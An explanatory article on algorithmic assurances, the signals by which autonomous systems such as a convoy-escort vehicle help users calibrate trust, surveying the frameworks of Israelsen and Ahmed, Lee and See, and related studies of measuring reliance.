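# Algorithmic assurances: how autonomous systems signal to users how far to trust them

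## Trust, reliance and the signals an autonomous system gives

An algorithmic assurance is a property or behaviour of an artificial agent that can raise or lower a user's trust in it. A car that displays how likely it is to overtake successfully gives an assurance, as does a robot that slows down near people. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study these signals because users seldom understand how an autonomous system works but still have to decide whether to let it act. They can miss its mistakes if they trust it too much, or fail to use it for things it does well if they trust it too little.

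Israelsen and Ahmed (2019), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, developed the idea of assurances into a general framework. Engineers also use "assurance" for the structured evidence they produce for certification to show that a system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed call that evidence hard assurance. Soft assurances are those that affect a user's trust and use of the system, and the paper calls them simply "assurances".

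### An escort vehicle and its supervisor

Israelsen and Ahmed explain their framework with one example. An unmanned ground vehicle leads a small convoy carrying an important passenger through a road network that also contains a hostile pursuer. The vehicle has to reach an exit quickly without meeting the pursuer, whose position it can only estimate from ground sensors that cover parts of the network, report intermittently and sometimes raise false alarms. It can go straight on, turn left or right, go back or stay where it is. Some routes let it locate the pursuer before heading for the exit but take much longer, while others are fast but leave the pursuer's position uncertain.

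A human supervisor monitors all this without knowing in detail how the vehicle makes its decisions. The supervisor can question the vehicle's actions, approve or reject its plans, switch its stance between "aggressive" and "conservative", and give it information about the pursuer from other sources.

The planner can treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making a series of decisions without seeing the true state of the world. It assigns a probability to each place the pursuer might be, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each sensor report, and picks the action with the highest average utility, a score that rewards a quick escape and penalises capture. Suppose the planner puts the chance that the pursuer is on the eastern road at 20%, and the sensor there fires nine times in ten when the pursuer is present and one time in ten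 when the road is empty. If the sensor fires, the probability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If the planner had started from 1%, the same alarm would have raised the probability to only about 8%. A supervisor who sees only a flashing light on a map cannot tell these two situations apart, and an assurance can supply this kind of missing information.

### The trust cycle

The cycle begins when the vehicle sends a signal, such as a report of a 70% chance of escape by the northern route. The supervisor's trust in the planner rises or falls in response, and the supervisor then approves the route, asks for another or takes the controls. The vehicle drives the route or computes a new one, and this response, along with any further report, gives the supervisor new evidence. Some commands concern only the task and fall outside the cycle. Israelsen and Ahmed also leave out any trust the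 agent might have in the user.

This framework defines an artificial agent broadly. An agent acts on a goal, either its own or one it is given, and has at least one of a list of capabilities. In an earlier version of the survey, Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, listed seven: reasoning, knowledge representation, planning, learning, perception, motion and manipulation, and interaction. A bottle-capping machine qualifies because it perceives bottles and moves caps onto them. Israelsen chose a broad definition because a method of assurance that works for a simple machine may also work for a complicated one.

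Israelsen and Ahmed, drawing on the human-factors researcher Miller, argue that a user who delegates a task to an autonomous system remains its supervisor. A supervisor needs to know whether the agent can do the task within the user's goals and limits, which takes less information than knowing exactly how it will do so. This is their answer to the possible objection that signals about an agent's workings defeat the purpose of autonomy by giving users back the complex reasoning they wanted to avoid. The escort supervisor, for example, doesn't need to follow the Bayesian arithmetic but does need to know that the planner's estimate of the pursuer's position has become very uncertain.

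Israelsen and Ahmed define trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly and securely becomes vulnerable to a trustee, or depends on it, after considering characteristics such as its competence, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See's influential review, *Trust in automation* (2004), defines it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The difference matters when inferring trust from behaviour, because Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene at each link. Operators may trust a system and still not use it because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators who are very confident in their own skill may also prefer manual control.

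Experiments have repeatedly found that people report trust in machines, but Lee and See warn against assuming that it works just as trust between people does. Automation has only the intentions its designers built into it, and it does not respond to being trusted as a colleague would. They cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), whose participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were delegating to an automatic controller and others to another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when participants believed their partner was a machine. When they believed it was a person, their sense of how trustworthy they themselves appeared also played a part. Israelsen accepts that trust in people and trust in technology differ but calls the difference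 negligible for practitioners. This is a convenient working assumption, but the pasteurisation result suggests some caution about it.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

A trust-related behaviour is anything a user does that reflects trust. In the escort example, the supervisor may accept a plan and follow it through, direct the vehicle to make a new one, or switch off the autonomy and drive by remote control. Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish good behaviours from bad using terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who studied how people use automation.

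Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions because they defer to it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the same vocabulary to AI agents and uses the related term automation bias for users' tendency to defer to a system's output even when they have contradictory evidence.

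Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Operators in some paper mills, for instance, rejected the automated controllers their employers had installed. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and trace many of these to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. With the escort sensors, if the pursuer is on the eastern road only 1% of the time, about eleven in every twelve alarms from that road will be false, and a supervisor who has sat through a dozen of them will start to ignore the sensor.

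Parasuraman and Riley blame abuse on designers and managers, who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave operators whatever work remains. They argue that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. Israelsen and Ahmed redefine abuse as the inappropriate application of an agent, and Israelsen's example is using a quadcopter under water. Israelsen and Ahmed want assurances to steer users away from misuse, disuse and abuse. This would be hard for abuse in the original sense, because the person who reads the signal is usually not the person who decided to buy the system.

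### Three beliefs that a signal can change

To say what an assurance acts on, Israelsen and Ahmed needed a model of trust with separate parts. They took one from McKnight and Chervany (2001), in *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships*, who had drawn together definitions from several disciplines so that researchers could compare their results. Adapted to artificial agents, it has four components:

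| Component | Meaning for a user of an artificial agent |
|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | A general tendency to be willing to depend on such agents |
| Institution-based trust | A belief that rules and circumstances favour success |
| Trusting beliefs | A belief that this agent has characteristics that benefit the user |
| Trusting intentions | A willingness to depend on this agent without controlling its every action |

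A person's disposition to trust forms in childhood and changes slowly, so a designer can do little about it. Beliefs and intentions about a particular agent fluctuate much faster. Disposition is also a poor guide to who will misuse a system. Lee and See report a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%.

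Israelsen and Ahmed selected three parts of this model as targets for assurances. Competence is the belief that the agent can do what the user needs, and predictability is the belief that the user can foresee what it will do. Both are trusting beliefs. Situational normality, a part of institution-based trust, is the belief that circumstances are ordinary enough for things to go well. In the escort example, a reported chance of escape bears mainly on competence, and an explanation of why the vehicle turned back may help the supervisor predict its next turn. A warning that the sensors are returning unexpected data bears on situational normality. This warning should lower trust for the moment, and an assurance that does so is working properly.

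There is good reason to treat competence and predictability separately. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large but constant error, and people could come to trust a system with a systematic fault once they had found a way to handle it. A designer who reports only an average success rate therefore leaves out something users care about. The choice of three targets also leaves out benevolence and integrity, which Israelsen and Ahmed include in their own definition of trust. This omission does little harm for a military escort vehicle, because its supervisor and owner presumably want the same thing. A shopper using a retailer's recommendation system has more reason to ask whose interests it serves.

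### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration means matching a user's trust to what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which can lead to disuse. They advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Statisticians also call forecasts calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. A vehicle can report perfectly calibrated probabilities in this sense while its supervisor still trusts it far too much or too little.

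Trust can match or fail to match capability in resolution and specificity as well as in calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A supervisor with high functional specificity might trust the vehicle's steering but doubt its estimate of the pursuer's position, while one with low functional specificity would trust or doubt the whole machine equally. With high temporal specificity, trust follows capability from moment to moment.

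A made-up case shows why the distinctions are needed. Suppose the planner succeeds on 95% of missions when the sensors work and 60% when they fail, and the sensors work on 70% of missions. Its overall success rate is then about 85%. A supervisor who expects 85% on every mission is right on average, but expects too little of the vehicle when the sensors work and far too much when they fail.

Trust also lags behind events. Lee and See describe work by Lee and Moray in which a first-order differential equation accounted for the way trust changes after a fault. In the simplest equation of this kind, trust moves from its old level T₀ towards a new level T₁ as

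T(t) = T₁ + (T₀ − T₁)e^(−t/τ),

quickly at first and then more slowly, covering about 63% of the distance in the time τ. A small τ corresponds to high temporal specificity. Lee and Moray's time-series model explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance, which is a great deal for a model of human behaviour, though it came from a simplified simulation of a plant.

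The lag matters more because operators who distrust a system tend not to use it, and so learn little about what it can do. The strength of this effect depends on the kind of automation. An operator can watch a display that highlights possible targets without relying on it, but can observe an automatic pump controller only by letting it run the pump. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not recover fully after a controller's reliability improves. It also means that two supervisors with nearly the same initial trust can end up trusting the system to very different degrees. One lets the escort vehicle drive, sees it succeed and comes to trust it, while the other drives by hand throughout and never sees what the vehicle can do.

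Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, describe calibrated trust as visible in the absence of both misuse and disuse. Under Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour, this is too simple, since an operator whose trust is exactly right may still lack the time to engage the system. Israelsen and Ahmed propose that designers calibrate trust-related behaviours instead of trust, partly because the trust people report can differ from what they do. Their ultimate goal is appropriate reliance, meaning that users rely on the system when this gives the better result and not otherwise.

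### Where the term comes from

Sheridan, an engineer who studied human supervision of machines, argued from the 1970s that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. Israelsen and Ahmed credit Sheridan and Hennessy, writing in 1984, with perhaps the earliest use of "assurance" in this context. In 1987 Muir introduced the field's notion of calibrated trust and predicted that trust in a machine would grow in stages, from predictability through dependability to faith. When she and Moray tested operators on a simulated plant, trust began with faith instead. Lee and See attribute the reversal to the operators having a written description of the automation's purpose, which counts as an assurance under the later definition, but no history yet of its performance.

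Online shopping raised the same problem, since customers had to judge vendors they would never meet. McKnight and Chervany wrote of "web vendor interventions", and Corritore, Kracher and Wiedenbeck (2003) of "trust cues", meaning properties of a website that influence whether customers trust the seller. Israelsen notes that McKnight and Chervany allowed a vendor's intervention to act directly on what a customer does, whereas an assurance can influence behaviour only through trust and cannot force it.

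Lee and See argued that because an operator often cannot observe automation directly, the content and format of the display largely determine whether trust matches capability. They cite a signal-detection experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) in which the display varied the brightness of sources according to their reliability, and participants gave more weight to the more reliable ones. Lillard and colleagues later used part of McKnight and Chervany's model to formally define assurances for autonomous systems. Israelsen widened the definition to any property or behaviour of an agent that affects trust, whether or not a designer intended the effect.

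Israelsen also claimed that work on interpretable, transparent, verified and explainable AI shares the same high-level aim, which is for users to be able to trust a system to operate in a certain way and to behave appropriately towards it. This connects a scattered literature but overstates what the work has in common. A scientist who wants an interpretable model to learn something about the climate may not have to decide whether to rely on a system, and Israelsen's own list of interested parties includes scientists who want to draw insights from their models.

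## The classification by Israelsen and Ahmed

Most of the research on trust in machines that Israelsen (2017) surveyed did not use the word "assurance". Israelsen sorted it by whether anyone had designed a signal to influence users' trust and whether the researchers had measured that influence on people. Two years later, Israelsen and Ahmed replaced this scheme with a list of properties that a designer can use to describe a single assurance. They focused mostly on one property, the level of integration.

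### The four quadrants

An explicit assurance is one that a designer created to affect a user's trust. An implicit assurance affects trust although nobody meant it to, and Israelsen compares it to a side effect of the design process. The example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has a sensor like a red eye. If HAL's designers chose this sensor because it was cheap, and users find it suspicious and trust HAL less, the sensor is an implicit assurance. If the designers chose it because studies showed that people trust advanced machines more readily with a red sensor than with a green one of the same shape, it is an explicit assurance.

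Israelsen also separates formal from informal treatments of trust. Researchers treat trust formally if they acknowledge a model of human trust and gather data from users to measure what an assurance does to it. They treat it informally if they refer to trust, or to something related such as interpretability, without gathering these data. The two distinctions together make four quadrants:

| | Formal treatment of trust | Informal treatment of trust |
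|---|---|---|
| Implicit assurances | Quadrant I: experiments on how a machine's existing properties, such as its reliability, affect trust | Quadrant IV: methods that make agents safer or better at measuring uncertainty, developed without users' trust in view |
| Explicit assurances | Quadrant II: signals that researchers designed to affect trust and tested on people | Quadrant III: explanations, interpretable models and similar aids that researchers did not test for their effect on trust |

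In Quadrant II, Chadalavada and colleagues (2015) had a robot project its intended path onto the floor, and participants rated it as more predictable, reliable and transparent when it did so. Zhang and colleagues, in Quadrant III, trained a model to predict when an image classifier would fail, but did not study how people respond to its warnings. In Quadrant IV, Lipton and colleagues (2016) gave a learning agent a "danger model" that predicts how likely it is to reach a catastrophe within a few steps. They wanted to improve the agent's learning, and readers need to know the literature on trust to see how the work relates to it.

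Researchers who measured trust mostly studied features that nobody had designed to affect it, while those who designed signals often did not check how the signals affected users. Israelsen suggests that experimenters in Quadrant I could find out how properties created by engineers in Quadrant IV, such as reliability, affect trust, and that designers could then turn these properties into explicit assurances. The goal is a sufficient set of assurances that are designed for the purpose and verified by experiment. Israelsen's conclusion puts this goal in Quadrant III, apparently by mistake, since it belongs in Quadrant II by the preprint's own definitions.

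The distinction between formal and informal treatment describes the research more than the signal itself. A warning from Zhang's model would move from Quadrant III to Quadrant II if someone tested its effect on users' trust, even if the warning stayed the same. The quadrants therefore help show where evidence is missing, but they are much less useful to a designer choosing a signal. Some papers also fit the quadrants badly. Dragan and Srinivasa worked out how a robot can move so that people guess its destination early, and tested this on participants, but they did not address trust. Israelsen put the paper in Quadrant II but admitted that it was hard to classify.

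### The axes of the 2019 survey

In 2019 Israelsen and Ahmed listed six ways to classify an assurance. They kept the explicit-implicit distinction but moved it to their discussion of future work, because they surveyed only assurances that someone had designed.

One axis is the information source, or what informs the assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed's two examples are observations of the user's behavior, which give the agent feedback, and established ideas in cognitive science, which guide the design. For instance, a designer who knows that people struggle with small probabilities might have the escort vehicle report "about 1 in 50" instead of 0.02. This axis is the least developed of the six. Neither example covers the data that many signals depend on, such as the planner's own probabilities.

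Another axis pairs the capability an assurance comes from with the dimension of trust it targets. A "planning-competence" assurance uses something about the agent's planning to inform the user's belief in its competence. Legible movement, which Dragan and Srinivasa studied, is a "motion-predictability" assurance. Israelsen's seven capabilities and the three targets (competence, predictability and situational normality) make 21 pairs. Israelsen and Ahmed suggest that researchers look for pairs the literature has missed, and ask whether a method that works for one capability also works for another. They wonder whether anyone has a satisfactory assurance for learning and situational normality. For the escort vehicle, this might be a warning that the present road network differs from the ones it learned on. They concede that the capabilities overlap, as do the dimensions of trust.

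Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish component from composite assurances, but they define these terms in two ways. Early in the survey, a component assurance links one capability to one dimension of trust, and a composite assurance draws on several capabilities. In their discussion of future work, a composite assurance is any combination of component assurances. A score that merges two measures of the same planner is composite only under the later definition. That definition is more useful to designers, because a combined score can hide a poor result on one measure whether the measures describe one capability or several.

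A tutoring assurance adapts to the user's characteristics and experience, so that the user learns over time to trust the agent appropriately. All other assurances are telling assurances, which treat every user alike. An escort vehicle that explained each turn to a new supervisor, and explained less as the supervisor got better at predicting its turns, would be tutoring. In 2019 Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research on tutoring users in a trust relationship.

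The mode of expression covers medium and method. The medium is how the assurance reaches the user, such as sight, sound or touch, and the method is the form it takes, such as a plot, a sentence or a gesture. In Israelsen's example, a person can look at a plot or, if blind, listen to a spoken description of it, which changes the medium but not the method. The wrong choice can make an assurance useless, like an alarm bell in a factory where the workers wear earplugs.

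The remaining axis, the level of integration, is how much the agent's core function depends on the assurance. An assurance is integral if the agent would do its main job much worse without it, and supplemental if the agent would do the job just as well. Most assurances lie between the two, and one agent can have many assurances at different points on the scale.

### Machine self-confidence as a composite

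The survey's main example of a composite assurance is a score that Aitken (2016) proposed in a master's thesis at the University of Colorado. Aitken called it machine self-confidence. The machine computes how well it can carry out a task, given the uncertainties in its knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to act. The score has five factors:

- Model validity measures whether the planner's model fits the present situation, for example whether the pursuer moves as the model assumes.
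- Expected outcome assessment uses the distribution of possible rewards to measure how favourable the result is likely to be.
- Solver quality measures how close the planner's approximate solution is likely to come to the best one.
- Interpretation of user commands measures how reliably the machine has translated its orders into suitable tasks and goals.
- Past performance adds the record of earlier missions, to make up for what the theory overlooks.

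The machine could then report a single value from −1 (a complete lack of confidence) through 0 (total uncertainty) to 1 (complete confidence), which a novice supervisor could read at a glance. Israelsen and Ahmed put the word "sum" in quotation marks, give no formula for this value, and leave open how to combine component assurances in general.

The choice of formula matters because an average of the five factors can hide a low score on one of them. Suppose one vehicle scores 0.4 on every factor, while another scores 0.9 on expected outcome, solver quality and past performance, 0.2 on model validity and −0.9 on interpretation of commands. Both average 0.4, so the second vehicle's supervisor cannot tell from the average that they should repeat the order before it moves.

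An average also treats the factors as independent. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2024) still treat each indicator as a factor of one overall indicator of competency, but they describe the dependencies between the underlying variables as asymmetric. One indicator tests whether the agent's model is sufficient, while the solver indicator assumes that it is. If the model is wrong, a high solver score shows only that the planner has found a good route for evading a pursuer who behaves differently from the real one, yet that score would still raise the vehicle's average.

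A designer could instead show the factors separately. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) lets each factor have its own scale, as long as it is clear which direction means more confidence. The supervisor could then see which factor is weak, but would have to read five scales, and Aitken had proposed the single value to avoid this kind of effort.

Researchers developed the factors one at a time. When Israelsen wrote in 2017, only expected outcome assessment had an algorithm, and solver quality had one by 2019. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) calculates solver quality by comparing a candidate solver's simulated rewards with the rewards a learned model predicts for a trusted solver. In one test, the trusted solver searched to a depth of eight and the candidates to depths of three and one. Expected outcome assessment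 and solver quality both describe the planner, so a score made from them alone would be composite only under the later of the survey's two definitions. As of 2019, nobody had tested the full score on users. The 2024 paper still lists how to validate this kind of self-assessment as an open question.

### Seven classes, from integral to supplemental

Israelsen and Ahmed divide designed assurances into seven classes by level of integration, because the level indicates when a designer needs to decide on an assurance. Designers have to consider an integral assurance early but can add a supplemental one much later.

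#### Value alignment

Value alignment is the most integral class. It means giving the agent a utility function that matches what the user wants. Let U_H(a, s) be the user's true score for taking action a in situation s, and U_A(a, s) the agent's score. Ideally the two functions pick out the same best action in every situation:

arg max U_A(a, s) = arg max U_H(a, s).

Suppose the escort supervisor gives an escape 100 points and subtracts half a point for each minute on the road. A northern route offers a 70% chance of escape in 10 minutes, and a southern route offers 90% in 30 minutes. The supervisor scores them 65 and 75 and prefers the southern route. If the designer set the planner to subtract 1.5 points per minute, the planner scores the routes 55 and 45 and sends the convoy north. The planner calculated correctly, but the supervisor sees a reckless choice and trusts the planner less.

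Here the agent's behaviour is the assurance. In the survey's example, the vehicle learns how to escape by safe reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning with safeguards against dangerous actions. An operator who remembers older models taking risks notices that the new one handles dangerous situations better. Designers must choose the utility function and the learning method at the start, because the rest of the vehicle's behaviour follows from them.

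#### Interpretable models

If a vehicle chooses its movements with a decision tree, a branching series of tests, the operator can look up why it did something. In the survey's example, the operator sees an unexpected turn, finds the conditions that led to it, and learns that the vehicle was poorly equipped for the move the operator thought best. Israelsen and Ahmed call a model interpretable only if people can follow the process the agent uses. An explanation generated afterwards for an opaque model may not describe this process, so they put explanations under self-assessment.

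This decision also comes early, since replacing a neural network with a decision tree means building a different planner. Israelsen and Ahmed note that interpretable models need not perform worse than opaque ones, but they take more work to build and are hard to transfer to other problems. A user who understands only part of the model may also draw the wrong conclusion from it.

#### Human-like behaviour

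People know how to read one another, so a designer can give a machine human-like gestures or manners. Some of these actions are slightly worse for the task but easier to understand. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) calculated movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it cannot do it. If the escort vehicle used this method, it might start towards one road at a junction and then take another. A supervisor who had expected it to take the first road could infer that some limitation ruled that road out. The motion planner has to produce the gesture, so the designer needs to allow for it while building the planner and decide how many seconds the vehicle can spare for it with a pursuer nearby.

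#### User interaction

In this class the user does part of the agent's work. The escort supervisor might report that the pursuer has just crossed a bridge, and the vehicle would combine this with its sensor data to update its estimate. The vehicle might also request information. Kaupp and Makarenko (2008) had a robot query its supervisor only when the value of the information outweighed the burden of asking, and used trials with people to set the threshold before deployment. By working with the vehicle, the supervisor learns what it can and cannot do. The designer must make the estimation algorithm accept human reports, which is easier before the algorithm is finished.

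#### Self-assessment

Self-assessments describe the limits of an agent's abilities, and designers can usually add them without changing its core functions. Some, such as the self-confidence score, estimate uncertainty, while others give a simplified explanation of a complex process. In the survey's example, the vehicle compares an unfamiliar road network with ones it has encountered before and reports high confidence in its solver before setting off.

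This can wait until later in the design, but only if the vehicle has the data to compute the report. Israelsen points out that an agent can express an explicit assurance only if it can calculate it or a designer has built it in. A sticker reading "trust me" would be a built-in assurance, though Israelsen expects it would be weak. A planner that never estimates the range of possible outcomes cannot report a chance of escape, even if the designer adds a display later.

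#### Information visualisation

Visualisation displays what the agent's models or processes produce in a form that helps users judge how far to trust the agent. Israelsen and Ahmed say that it tends to concern outcomes, whereas self-assessment concerns the agent's own abilities. Their example is a panel from Hutchins and colleagues (2015), with indicators that show how a sensor's uncertainty affects the quality of its output and the mission. With this panel, the escort supervisor could see that sensor uncertainty is unlikely to do much harm in the current weather. Designers can add a panel late, but Hutchins and colleagues relied on expert ratings of how well each component performs, which someone has to collect.

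#### User assessment

At the supplemental end, the agent does little or nothing to prepare information for the user, who has to interpret raw data or simply watch. For example, the escort supervisor can see the vehicle's position on a map and its speedometer reading, which is very high even though the vehicle is not moving. The supervisor remembers from training that this probably means its wheels are spinning or its underside has caught on the ground, and sends help.

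This class is tempting because a designer can add a raw display at any stage, but Israelsen and Ahmed list the assumptions it relies on. Users must be able to form a good enough mental model of the agent, and must have similar enough abilities and experience to draw the right conclusions. More compelling sources of information must not interfere, and common cognitive biases must not distort users' judgement over time. These assumptions are plausible for a trained military crew but much less so for buyers of a consumer product.

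Israelsen and Ahmed expect supplemental assurances to influence users less than integral ones, and warn designers not to count on the same effects from both. They base this on how the two classes work and report no experiment that compares them directly.

### Four signals from one vehicle

The table classifies four signals that the escort supervisor might receive. The entries are one interpretation of the scheme, and several are open to dispute.

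| Axis | Reported chance of escape | Hesitant turn | Worn tyres | Displayed speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit or implicit | Explicit | Explicit if a designer programmed it as a gesture, otherwise implicit | Implicit | Explicit if the designer meant it to help users judge the vehicle, otherwise implicit |
| Information source | The planner's probabilities | Knowledge of how people read movement, if programmed | None that a designer chose | A speed sensor |
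| Source capability | Planning | Motion | None of the seven | Perception |
| Target trust dimension | Competence | Competence and predictability | Competence | Situational normality and competence |
| Component or composite | Component | Component | Component at most | Component |
| Tutoring or telling | Telling | Telling | Telling | Telling |
| Mode of expression | Number on a screen | Movement on a video feed | Appearance | Dial on a screen |
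| Class | Self-assessment | Human-like behaviour, if programmed | User assessment, if any | User assessment |
| Level of integration | Towards supplemental | Towards integral, going by its class | Supplemental | Supplemental |

The reported chance of escape fits two classes. It concerns an outcome, which suggests visualisation, but expected outcome assessment is a factor in machine self-confidence, which Israelsen and Ahmed place under self-assessment. A reasonable solution is to count the calculation as self-assessment and its display as visualisation. The reported chance depends on the sensors and the planner's model of the road network as well as on planning, which arguably makes it a composite by the survey's earlier definition.

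Whether the supervisor interprets the hesitant turn correctly depends on its cause. If a designer programmed it as a gesture, the supervisor is right to infer that the vehicle could not take the other road. But the planner may have changed course halfway through the turn because a sensor raised an alarm. The supervisor would see the same movement and might wrongly draw the same conclusion.

The worn tyres show a gap in the list of capabilities. Israelsen wrote that an assurance cannot exist without some source capability. But an old vehicle looks old whether or not it can plan or perceive, and Israelsen's examples of features that might obscure a designed signal include loose panels and rust holes. One could keep the rule by saying that the supervisor reads the tyres as evidence about motion. The "source" would then be the capability that the user takes the signal to be about, rather than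 the one that produces it.

### Objections to the scheme

The 2019 survey by Israelsen and Ahmed defines algorithmic assurances differently in its abstract and its body. The abstract describes them as programmed components "expressly designed to calibrate user trust", while the body includes any property or behaviour of an agent that can raise or lower trust. Worn tyres meet only the broad definition. Safe reinforcement learning may not meet the narrow one either, because researchers generally develop it to prevent accidents. Israelsen classed it among the implicit assurances of Quadrant IV in 2017, but the 2019 survey puts it in the most integral class of designed assurances.

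The narrow definition suits the survey's readers, who build systems. They can program a component, compare it with others and improve it, whereas nobody can write a guide to everything a user might notice. The two definitions are compatible if "algorithmic" marks out a subset, so that worn tyres are an assurance but not an algorithmic one. The broad definition reflects the fact that users respond to whatever they see. Supervisors may distrust a vehicle because it is rusty, even if its designer has built an excellent report of the planner's competence. The broad definition also covers misleading signals, such as the "trust me" sticker, which a designer might use to raise trust without calibrating it. Its drawback is that almost anything could qualify, even the colour of the paint, and only tests with users can show which features matter. It is still the better definition for explaining what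 users do, because their trust changes for reasons that no designer planned.

The classification of observed reliability changed in a similar way. In 2017 Israelsen classed the experiments on it as studies of implicit assurances. In 2019 Israelsen and Ahmed put several of the same experiments under user assessment, one of their seven classes of designed assurance. Israelsen had already conceded that one could call reliability explicit in these studies, but chose to follow the researcher's intention. This choice is defensible, because an experimenter who varies a robot's reliability to see how people react is not offering them a signal. If study alone made a property explicit, every property studied would be explicit. However, the choice replaces the designer's intention, on which the definition depends, with the researcher's.

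The 2019 choice can also be defended, because a designer can decide to let users judge performance for themselves and support this by displaying raw data or training them to recognise signs of failure. Most of the conflict would disappear if performance that users happen to see were separated from evidence that a designer gives them for judging it. For example, if engineers made a vehicle reliable so that it would finish its missions, a supervisor who happens to see it succeed receives an implicit assurance. A log of past missions that a designer gives the supervisor for judging the vehicle is an explicit assurance.

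A more basic objection is that users cannot see a designer's intentions. Israelsen accepts this and writes that to a user all assurances are the same. Even a missing signal can act as an assurance. A supervisor who receives no report of uncertainty may conclude that the vehicle is perfectly confident or, after seeing earlier plans fail, that this plan must be flawed too. Knowing whether an assurance is explicit or implicit therefore isn't enough to predict how someone will react.

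The distinction is still useful to designers, because an explicit assurance has an intended meaning that they can test. If the gesture at the junction is meant to show that a road is impassable, designers can ask supervisors what they took it to mean. An implicit assurance has no intended meaning, so designers must first discover that people are reading something into it. Israelsen proposes letting an operator work with the vehicle and then rank its features by how much they affected trust. A designed signal near the bottom may need a redesign, while one near the top had influence, though it could have been in the wrong direction. The ranking would also show whether rust matters more than the planner's report, but it relies on what people say about their trust, which Israelsen elsewhere considers a weaker guide than what they do.

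The order of the seven classes is also questionable. Israelsen and Ahmed place human-like behaviour closer to the integral end than user interaction. By their own test, though, the escort vehicle could escape just as well without its gesture, perhaps a few seconds faster, while losing the supervisor's reports could leave it with a much worse estimate of where the pursuer is. They would reply that each class covers a wide stretch of the scale and that only individual assurances have definite positions on it. The order then describes typical cases, and a designer should apply the test to each assurance instead of relying on its class.

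None of the axes covers whether a signal is accurate. Suppose two vehicles each report a 70% chance of escape, but one succeeds on 70% of these missions and the other on 40%. Their reports would have the same entries in the table above. This omission is reasonable in a guide for designers, who can settle every axis before the vehicle is used, whereas accuracy has to be measured on real missions and changes with the conditions. But a supervisor can't use an assurance's classification to judge whether to believe it.

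## Measuring whether an assurance leads to appropriate reliance

A designer has to test an assurance on people to find out whether it helps them. Researchers either ask users how much they trust the system or observe their trust-related behaviour. These measures often disagree, and neither shows on its own whether users relied on the system at the right times.

### Questionnaires and observed behaviour

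Most experimenters have measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of a session, which misses changes during the session. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials. In each trial, they tried to pick out an image they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. An error by the aid reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and a correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. Two people could therefore rate the same aid differently because one of them caught its mistakes.

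Ratings also interrupt the user. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, consider them too intrusive for real work, and note that physiological measures such as heart rate and gaze usually need special equipment. They prefer to observe which tasks users hand over, what level of automation they pick and whether they accept advice. Observing behaviour gives no information when users have nothing to decide, and behaviour also depends on things other than trust, such as time pressure.

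People who report more trust in a system tend to rely on it more, but reported trust only partly predicts reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported greater reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so (a correlation of 0.425). *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a gap between the trust that military aviators reported and their use of automation, though the study had only 17 participants.

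An older set of experiments shows how the two measures can mislead a designer. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), university students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they were told why it might err. This explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve them. According to Israelsen and Ahmed, feedback on the aid's performance tended to raise the trust that students reported, but their decisions did not reflect this.

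A designer who had only the questionnaires would have overestimated the effect of the feedback. With the explanation, questionnaire scores and behaviour changed together, so comparing them would have revealed no problem. But both measures would have risen for a bad aid as well as a good one, so agreement between them shows that an assurance has an effect, but not that the effect is good.

### Whether to calibrate trust or behaviour

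The feedback result is one reason Israelsen and Ahmed prefer calibrating behaviour to calibrating trust. They also argue that trust has several dimensions, that nobody can measure it directly, and that people do not always rate it consistently. Two supervisors may approve the same plan with quite different levels of trust. A designer can observe behaviour and check whether an assurance has changed it.

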